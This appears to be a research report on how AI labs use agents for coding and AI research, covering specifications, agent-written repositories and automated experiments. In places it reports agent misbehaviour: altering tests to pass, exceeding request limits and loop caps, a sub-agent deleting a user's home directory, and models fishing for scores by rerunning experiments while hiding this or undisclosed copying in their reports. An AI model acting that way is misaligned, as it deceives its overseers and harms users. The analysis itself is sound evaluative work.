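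The trial quizzed participants immediately after the task, so it measured how well they learned something new. It supports the view of the senior engineer at Anthropic who said they would be more worried if they were at the start of their career, since they had learned to judge code by writing it "the hard way". The trial didn't test whether people lose skills they already have, so it isn't evidence about whether that engineer's own judgement will last.

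### Later studies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

No lab seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 questions. In March 2026 Anthropic polled research staff about how much they produced, not which tasks they did. In October 2026 the company released a survey of 1,334 employees, ten times as many as in 2025. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes it as a comparison with a poll of 10,980 American adults. Comparing staff with the general public doesn't replace asking engineers again what they delegate.

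Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on company records for a second Anthropic study from the same day, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, they used personnel files, agent logs, calendars, Slack threads and interview scorecards, and talked to 17 employees. They found that human attention had come to limit what agents could produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. In response, staff were building tools to keep track of agents and monitoring long chains of automated work, which the researchers call "meta-work".

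In 2025, engineers used "manager of AI agents" mostly to describe how their job felt. A year later, Wilmers and colleagues could see the change in the company's records. Dominguez highlights the finding that agents spent about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little. The time people need to read agents' work is more worrying, because the engineers of 2025 justified their use of Claude by saying that they checked its work. If a person's agents write more than the person can read, some of it has to go unread or be checked another way.

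Hochstein, who writes about software and accidents, also connects the study to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science from the 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work and creates some entirely new work, rather than simply reducing it.

The closest equivalent at OpenAI is a study of usage logs, in which Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents each employee ran at once in the week before June 11, 2026. Only 10.7% never ran more than one, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. These figures are peaks, and agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds, so a single busy minute that week could put someone in the top group. The median employee had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11. Managing several agents was normal at OpenAI, but for most people it didn't take up the whole day.

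Johnston and colleagues found from the logs that people at every level of OpenAI used Codex for a wide range of technical and organisational work, though managers and executives used it more for collaboration. The division was less simple than the popular prediction that junior staff will use agents to write code while senior staff use them to manage.

OpenAI had also interviewed engineers in 2025 for its guide *How OpenAI uses Codex*. The tasks it lists are much like Anthropic's: understanding code, refactoring, improving performance and writing tests. But the guide promotes a product and doesn't include figures for how common each task was, so it can't show which tasks mattered most.

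Google has published less about its engineers. *Five strategies for deeper AI adoption at work* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarises a study in which Stanford researchers observed the company's staff for 18 months. Many were stuck in "simple substitution", using AI for tasks they already did and often spending more effort than they saved. The successful ones redesigned how they worked. The summary covers Google staff in general and has no figures for particular tasks. In April, Willison (2026) quoted a second-hand claim that 20% of Google's engineers were heavy users of agents, 20% refused to use them and the rest still relied on chat-style tools. Google disputed the claim. It is weak evidence about Google because the numbers are suspiciously round and came from one conversation with a director.

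### What staff said in 2026

The comments in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* come from internal discussions in which employees were free to complain. Anthropic chose which ones to publish, so they can't show how common a view was, but they do show how far some jobs had changed since the interviews. In August 2025, most respondents had said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. In the later comments, one person said that humans had the ideas and models implemented, tested and evaluated them about ten times faster than before. Another thought people's remaining advantage was their ability to see beyond the immediate task.

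More help didn't necessarily make the work calmer. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) includes the phrase "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", which is the complaint of someone with plenty of agents and too little time to answer them.

In May 2026, one employee said that on days when everything works, they feel that nothing they do matters, because automation does it all better and faster. On days when everything breaks, they can't tell why, and realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The engineers who worried about supervision in 2025 mostly feared losing skills over several years. This employee's problem was more immediate, because even a very good programmer would struggle to repair a system after losing track of how it was built.

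## How does a team work when its engineers write no code by hand?

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started a product in an empty repository (the store of a project's files and their history) and agreed not to write any of its code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's next five months. Codex agents wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. By February 2026 the product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and some outsiders were testing an early version.

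By then the repository held about a million lines, roughly 1,500 pull requests of the agents' work had been merged, and the team had grown to seven. Lopopolo puts the average at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, 1,500 pull requests would take one engineer about 430 days, which is consistent with an average team of four working weekdays for five months.

Lopopolo also estimates that writing the same code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Nobody tested this, and people would probably have written less code. For example, Codex sometimes rewrote part of a public library because its own version was easier for it to work with, while a person would usually have used the library. The speedup on the product itself was therefore probably less than tenfold.

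The rule against writing code by hand was deliberate. When Codex got stuck, the engineers couldn't fix the code themselves, so they had to work out which tool or piece of information it lacked and get Codex to add it. This made progress in the first weeks slower than they had expected.

### From a vague request to a specification

At OpenAI, the engineers began by deciding what mattered most and turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished change must meet. An acceptance test runs the software to check whether it meets one of these conditions.

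Suppose a researcher wants an agent to "make training runs restart by themselves after a crash". A specification to replace that request might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | A crashed run restarts within five minutes without anyone's help |
| Behaviour | The run saves its state after every 100 batches of data and resumes from the latest save |
| Limits | Leave the order of the data and all training settings alone |
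| Acceptance test | Train a small model on 1,000 numbered batches. Train it again from the same starting point, but kill the program during batch 650. The second run must resume at batch 601 and end with an identical model |

Without the last row, an agent could write a program that saves the model but not its place in the data. After the crash, the program would load the model as it stood after batch 600 but start reading the data from batch 1 again. If it stopped after 1,000 batches in total, the model would have trained on the first 400 batches twice and never seen the last 400.

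Nothing would crash or print an error. The agent's own tests could all pass, because the saved file would exist and load correctly, and training would continue. The training scores might even look slightly better than usual, since models tend to do well on data they have already seen. The second row requires the program to save "its state", but an agent could easily take that to mean only the model.

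Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, reports a case in which 38 unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program) passed although the feature didn't work at all. Agents also sometimes alter a test to make it pass. Roy's solution is to have a fresh agent, which knows nothing about how the first one wrote the code, try the finished product as a user would.

A fresh tester helps less if the specification is wrong. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, most of whom let agents draft the specification and write the tests. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents do everything else.

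The "Limits" row is useful too. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a pilot that ran Claude Code with another company's model on 76 pairs of tasks. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt had no statement of what was and wasn't allowed, and in none when the prompt ended with one.

### What the OpenAI team built for its agents

A specification doesn't help much if the agent lacks the background to follow it. Codex could use only what it could find while working, so a design decision made in a chat thread had no effect on its work. The team moved this knowledge into the repository.

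At first the engineers put all their guidance for the agents in one long instruction file. The file left the agents less room for the task and soon went out of date. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to separate design documents, plans and product specifications. Automated checks looked for broken links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searched for documentation that no longer matched the code.

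Writing everything down is harder in an old project. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, one of whom said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. A person can ask a colleague why the code looks the way it does, but a model can't.

As Codex produced more code, the engineers ran out of time to test it. They gave each agent its own running copy of the application, which it could operate through a web browser. The agent could take screenshots, read the application's logs and measure how long things took. An engineer could then ask for a service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could keep working until it measured a start time below that. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

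The team also set the program's structure early, with strict rules about which parts could depend on which others. Automated checks enforced these rules, and their error messages included instructions the agent could use to correct the problem. When written advice didn't work, the engineers turned it into a check.

Agents don't always follow written instructions, so there is good reason to prefer checks. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, an agent had to stop work whenever it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 inspections but stopped only four times. Most of the changes were harmless and came from Abdo and Brom's own requests or from other software, but the rule made no exception for them. In another project they describe, the prompt limited a loop to 30 rounds, but the agents ran 67.

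The supporting code and documentation can grow larger than the product. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software engineering professor who spent 12 weeks using agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to disabled readers. The product had 420,000 lines, while the tests, automated checks, documentation and agent tools took up 1.16 million. If OpenAI's repository had the same proportions, about 270,000 of its million lines would belong to the product. Davis and colleagues describe the professor's main job as noticing which failures recurred and adding permanent checks for them.

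### Review, merging and the Friday cleanup

An engineer at OpenAI started a task by describing it and letting Codex open a pull request. Codex reviewed its own changes, had other agents review them too, and revised the code until all the agents approved it. People could read the result but didn't have to. By February 2026, Codex could sometimes fix a reported bug and merge the fix from a single prompt, recording one video of the bug and another showing it fixed.

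The team let agents merge code with few obstacles, reasoning that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting would hold up work. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible in a project that produced code more slowly. Whether it is sensible also depends on what the code does. An engineer can reverse a bad change to an internal product in minutes, but a bad change to a training run could waste weeks of computing.

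Some problems appeared only after code was merged. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They couldn't keep up, so they wrote down what good code should look like and had background agents search for violations and propose fixes. A person could review most of these fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't say how much cleanup time this saved.

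### Boris Cherny's practice at Anthropic

Cherny works similarly on Claude Code, an existing product. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026) describes him running five sessions on his laptop and another five to ten on Anthropic's website. Each local session has its own copy of the code so the agents don't overwrite each other's work.

Cherny first discusses a plan with Claude. Once he likes the plan, he lets Claude edit files without asking for approval each time, and Claude can usually finish the job in one attempt. When Claude changes the web version of Claude Code, it also opens a browser and tests the changes. Cherny thinks that giving Claude a way to check its work makes the result two to three times better, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

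Cherny's team keeps a shared file of Claude's past mistakes, which Claude reads when it works. When he sees a new mistake in a colleague's pull request, he tags Claude there to add the lesson to the file. Some work still fails, and he abandons 10–20% of sessions.

In January 2026 Cherny said he had shipped 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). That is seven times the daily average of an engineer on the OpenAI team, but his pull requests were probably much smaller. The 259 he had reported the previous month added 40,000 lines, or about 150 each, while OpenAI's million lines averaged about 670 per pull request. By that measure, an engineer at OpenAI added more code per day than Cherny did.

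Cherny's changes also removed 38,000 lines that month, so the net increase was only 2,000 lines. He was mostly reworking an existing program, whereas the OpenAI team was building a new one.

Twenty-seven pull requests in a ten-hour day leave about 22 minutes for each, including planning, testing and correction. Running agents in parallel makes this feasible, but nobody could study every change closely at that pace. Cherny's team still reviews code, and relies on Claude's testing to catch the obvious problems first.

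Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Cherny was managing tens of thousands of agents at once on some days. He can't have directed each one himself, so other agents must have been passing on the work. Delegation between agents can go badly wrong. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed described an agent that started several thousand others. Those agents lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

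Cherny limits this risk by approving safe commands in advance. He turns off permission checks only for long tasks in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. In a survey by Lyu and colleagues, about 81% of agent builders considered such technical limits effective.

### Do specifications save effort?

In specification-driven development, engineers write a specification before an agent writes the code. The limited evidence so far suggests that this mostly moves effort from coding to planning and checking. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed study that had measured the practice's effects.

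Agarwal and colleagues come closest to a broad account, combining their interviews with Reddit discussions and the files of 266 public projects. Many practitioners said they planned more so that they would have less to redo. One team on Reddit compared working from specifications with simply prompting an agent. Using specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long, and the team couldn't show that the code was any better. Most of the practitioners found agents more reliable with specifications, but the models were improving at the same time.

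Many of them also skipped specifications for small changes, bug fixes and throwaway scripts. This seems sensible, because describing a one-line fix can take longer than making it. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the public projects described new features.

Agents can draft a specification in minutes, so people spend much of their effort reading it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this makes it rational to write a specification before the code by default. But Agarwal and colleagues found that most users of these methods who hadn't built the tools themselves read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. In the student projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, one prompt for a specification was just "you can write the spec".

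A specification that nobody reads takes little human effort but probably achieves little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of a specification's benefit comes from developers having to work out what they want before they delegate. That would explain why people valued agents that asked them good questions. It would also mean that developers who generate a specification from a one-line prompt skip the most useful part of writing one.

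Keeping a specification accurate takes more work. If a later change extends a login session from 30 minutes to 60, someone has to update the specification or the next agent may change the session back to 30. More than three quarters of the specifications in the public projects also described how to build the software, and most of those named functions, files or library versions. Such details go out of date whenever someone reorganises the code, even if the program behaves as before.

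*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) shows how much of the effort can move to the agent. Abenhaïm's agent changed a basic assumption in a program of 717,725 lines, so that closing a window no longer stopped the AI's work. The agent spent about eight hours checking and revising the specification, in 14 rounds averaging 35 minutes. It wrote the code in less than two and a half hours, then checked it against the specification in 17 more rounds, each lasting from several minutes to well over an hour.

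These rounds corrected about 85 faults in the specification and 116 in the code. Abenhaïm skimmed the specification, decided when to continue and didn't review the code. He saw no bugs when he first ran the program or in about thirty later sessions. The models cost $2,430 over three days. The method probably saved a good deal of human effort here but had the agent do far more work. However, Abenhaïm didn't try the task any other way, and his company distributes the agent.

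Abdo and Brom had less success. An AI reviewer reported serious defects in 15 of 20 specifications, plans and similar documents the first time it read them. The agents finished every planned task in only five of the nine jobs, some of which were books rather than software. Abdo and Brom had no comparison group either, so it isn't clear whether a simpler method would have worked better.

### Why these results may not carry over

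OpenAI's team started with an empty repository and arranged everything in it to suit Codex, but much of the code at an AI lab is older. Abenhaïm's experiment is encouraging because it involved a large existing program, though he had written that program alone, using the same method throughout.

The users were also unusually skilled. Cherny built the tool he uses, and the professor in the study by Davis and colleagues had 16 years of experience in software engineering and research. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), about a university course, concludes that the method requires more expertise than casual prompting because students must understand and check the documents agents produce.

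Cost is a bigger obstacle outside the labs than inside them. Lopopolo doesn't report what the agents cost to run, and engineers at a company that makes its own models can probably use them far more freely than a customer can. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, people who paid for tokens themselves were the most worried about the expense.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell these agents, and companies rarely publish their failed experiments. Lopopolo's account is more credible because it includes the slow start and the lost Fridays. He warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same autonomy without a similar investment in tools, and that nobody yet knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

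The practice has at least spread beyond a few famous engineers. In Lyu and colleagues' study, another agent builder reported submitting more than 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any by hand.

The OpenAI team, Cherny and Abenhaïm were all building software, though, and could say beforehand what the finished program should do. The test for restarting a training run works because the restarted run should match an uninterrupted one. A researcher testing a new idea often has no known answer to compare with, so an unexpected result could be a discovery or a bug.

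## Which research tasks have moved to agents, and which remain with people?

Agents can now carry out most of an experiment once someone has decided what it should test. When a problem has a clear score, they can also choose the experiments, sometimes better than experts. People still pick the problems, decide how to measure success, and judge whether a result is worth anything. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected roughly this order, with AI taking over engineering before idea generation.

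### Implementing and running an experiment

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented chips for its experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers then reviewed the agents' work.

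The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the fault. The only technical problem people had to solve was a bug in the software connecting the model to its tools. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

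OpenAI reported a similar case from its own work in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol needed only a brief prompt to choose the training settings, select the chips and run the post-training script for a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI credited Sol with saving its researchers several weeks but didn't mention this in the 81-page document on the model's testing and safety. If the script already existed, as the description suggests, people had made most of the decisions about method before Sol started.

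Anthropic tests each model it releases on one narrow part of this work, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, aiming to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

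Anthropic warns that the size of the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. If the original program takes 52 minutes, the human's version would take 13 minutes and Claude's would take one. The human has halved the running time twice, and Claude has halved it between five and six times. A lab's main training code probably can't be halved that many times, because engineers have already spent years tuning it.

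The comparison with people is also rough, since Anthropic doesn't say how far a researcher would get in a week. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the task stays the same, and they show a very large improvement in under a year.

Agents have beaten specialists at this kind of work outside the labs too. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that rewrote a piece of chip code used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Its version was more than 15% better than the best human ones. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

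### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

When agents try to make code faster, there is little doubt about what to try next, because timing the code shows whether each change helped. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which the agents had to devise the experiments themselves. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

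The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. In the invented example, the humans would have reached about 65% and the agents just over 79%. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings with each other.

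The agents had much more working time, since two people working full-time for a week put in only about 80 hours. This matters little to a lab that wants an answer, because agents can run in parallel and $18,000 is a modest sum for a research project. The bigger problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can do well on a small test by exploiting a quirk of that test, and the score alone doesn't show whether it did. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

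Agents at Anthropic also did well on a second set of problems that had these features. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Before the agents could start, someone had to identify each failure and find a way to measure it.

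Neither study shows how much of the agents' success came from good choices and how much from fast programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. In each of its eight tasks, which include selecting training data and fine-tuning models, the participant describes an experiment in words. The same coding agent then implements it for every participant and reports the result. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

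Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 20 hours of chip time and the model used 10, the model's multiplier would be 2x.

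The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15x to 4.37x, so it was probably better than the best experts on these tasks, but possibly only slightly. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert. At that price, even a model somewhat worse than the experts would be useful, because a lab could run about 30 attempts for the cost of one expert attempt.

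The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months. Recent models have improved mainly by reaching results of a given quality faster.

Every task also came with a fast and accurate score, which researchers at a lab often don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks, in which the model didn't know how its work would be scored and had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the harder versions, so they might have slowed down too. But the drop fits the other evidence that agents lose much of their advantage when nobody gives them a way to measure their progress.

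### Interpreting results and choosing the next step

Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores because training involves random choices. If two identical runs score 71.0 and 71.6, a change that raises a single run's score by 0.4 may have had no effect. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the better models, rarely repeated a run to check.

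People also tended to change one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through unless the program had a bug. These habits didn't stop the leading models from matching the experts on small problems with low-noise scores. The same habits could do much more harm on a large training run, where a team might spend weeks on the wrong idea after misreading one result.

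Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research, using its own researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In these sessions, the researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models, given only the work up to that moment, proposed what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

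Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The 64% comes from moments Anthropic chose because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so even a mediocre adviser could win fairly often by suggesting something else. It therefore doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

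How often Claude would win in an ordinary session depends on how common detours and strong moves are. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong moves, Claude would win 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves, or about 24% overall. It would win most of the comparisons only if more than two thirds of the decisions were detours, which is implausible for professional researchers at Anthropic. Real sessions also include many decisions that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, which neither set covers.

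The models can still be compared, because each faced the same 129 moments. The 13-point rise is probably real, though each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The results also suggest that a second opinion from Claude could have improved many of the decisions that went wrong. But researchers on a detour don't yet know they are on one, and accepting all of Claude's suggestions would spoil more good decisions than it would fix bad ones. Researchers therefore still have to judge which suggestions to take.

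### Inventing a method

An agent that chooses experiments well can make a lot of progress by combining known techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a new one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to develop a new post-training method. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

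On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training considerably slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains from breaking the terms of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models wrote reports that made their work look better than it was. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report didn't mention its reruns at all. Both reports also described the new mechanisms in detail, although they did little.

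This behaviour makes delegation less useful, because the researcher still has to check whether the method works and whether it is new, which takes a good deal of expertise. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no attempts by their agents to hide or misrepresent experiments, apart from five cases in which one agent gave a false result and the agent supervising it caught the error. The tasks may explain the difference. Owen and Bye asked for a higher score, which an agent could get by rerunning the same experiment, whereas an agent writing a paper could finish it with a negative result.

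The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched its results. Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 began implementing the method but abandoned it after several bad results. So a model can fail to make a method work even when its training data included the paper. This also qualifies the finding that agents can do all the engineering, because an unfamiliar training method may run without errors and still need many small corrections before it improves results.

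The 15% is limited evidence. Owen and Bye used only one method as their standard, and they chose it from published successes. Many researchers could use 3,000 hours of chip time looking for a better training method without finding one, and their failures rarely become papers. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits affected Epoch AI's test, the result understates what Anthropic's own staff can get from the model.

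Jaffe and Sherburn looked for inventions in a larger body of work by having a model compare 540 of the AI participants' final submissions with the published literature and classify them. Some used an existing recipe with different settings, some combined known techniques, and a few modified a known technique. None included a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

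These tasks can't show whether people are better than models at inventing methods, because the human experts didn't invent any either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted an existing recipe, 72% combined known techniques and 8% modified a known technique. The tasks rewarded skilled use of what was already known, and 40 hours on one chip may not be enough for anything more ambitious.

Human inventions sometimes produce large gains. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One deep improvement was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model during training, which came from original research by people and cut the training time by 21%.

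### Carrying out a whole project

Both papers' authors thought the first hypotheses from Kirgis and colleagues' agents were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But they rejected the agents' finished papers without hesitation, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. They tested these ideas on small, often hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. One agent had to find a way for a certain kind of model to detect when new data differ from the data it has already processed. It rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

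The other agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had been told to explore for longer, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check how much was left at any time.

A separate AI reviewer read each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a different approach, even though they could have assigned a fresh agent to do it.

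This contrasts sharply with the 76% success rate that Anthropic reports for its most open-ended coding sessions. An agent writing a paper has no signal of success like the one an engineer gets when a training job stops crashing, and these agents were poor at judging for themselves whether their work was good enough.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The agents had no option to report failure, so writing up a weak negative result may have been the only way to finish. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely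 that the problem lay in one model or its tools.

### Judging research and choosing problems

The AI reviewers in these projects rejected two papers that the experts also rejected. This doesn't show that they have good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested judgement more directly. Models were shown 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and had to choose the better proposal in each. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored close to chance and one below it.

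Guessing on all 92 pairs would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so the best result in August is barely distinguishable from guessing. The low score in November needn't mean the newer model has worse judgement. But the models Wang tested were much better than their predecessors at programming, and there is no sign that they had improved at this task.

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that *TASTE* compares models with experts' preferences, whereas theirs uses the results of experiments. Experts may like a proposal that fails or dislike one that turns out to be important. The 77% for humans suggests that informed people often disagree about which proposal is better. A model with unusual but excellent judgement could therefore score low on *TASTE*, though nothing suggests that these models have such judgement.

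*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six models with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models worked from the literature as it stood in 2025. Their proposals covered many of the same tasks and general methods, but rarely included the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. This fits the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, where the agents began with sensible ideas but couldn't turn them into good experiments.

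In *IdeaTaste*, experts reviewed research proposals without knowing which came from AI. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Experts may be biased towards familiar ideas, but their ratings make it less likely that these proposals were good ideas that researchers had missed.

METR also tested models' judgement on work its own staff do, by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and what would count as success. People had already made those decisions in every study where agents beat researchers.

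### Will research taste stay with people?

Anthropic says people have better research taste than models "for now". It says models may never acquire good taste, or they may learn it as they have learned other skills they once lacked.

The best argument for the first possibility is that models are harder to train on work that takes a long time to check. Much of their recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the ones that work. This is practical when a program can check a solution in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. Even then, a project can fail for reasons unrelated to the original idea. A lab may complete only a few hundred substantial projects in the time it takes to check millions of programs.

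Anthropic argues for the second possibility by noting that models once failed to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, tasks that also seemed to require something training couldn't provide. The rise from 51% to 64% in its test of next steps supports this view, as does the rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. This is a useful part of research taste, because a researcher who can predict an outcome needn't use computing power to run the experiment. The models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess (that the score will be the same as last time) and the best prediction possible given random variation. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This progress is steady but much slower than a doubling every three months.

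Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work show that AI has also improved at messier tasks. In an earlier trial, AI failed at every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% on a broader set of Epoch's work, including planning research projects. The trials used different tasks, and the second included graphic design, so they are only rough evidence about research judgement.

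Much of the disagreement comes from using "taste" for several skills. The evidence of rapid improvement is about choosing experiments once someone has defined the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they didn't measure the choice of problems. Most of the evidence of weakness is about choosing problems, judging proposals and recognising when to abandon an approach. Progress in choosing experiments may well carry over to these other skills, but this is still a guess.

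The sceptical evidence is also limited, because most of it comes from testing a few models once, and some of those models were out of date within months. A poor result in July is little help in predicting whether the next model will do better. The repeat of *TASTE* is an exception because it tested later models on the same pairs, but with only 92 pairs it could easily miss a small improvement.

Anthropic also argues that a lab may not need its models to have much research taste. It describes most AI progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, so people could supply the directions while agents did everything else. Kirgis and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that they don't know how much frontier development depends on the kind of open-ended research their agents failed at.

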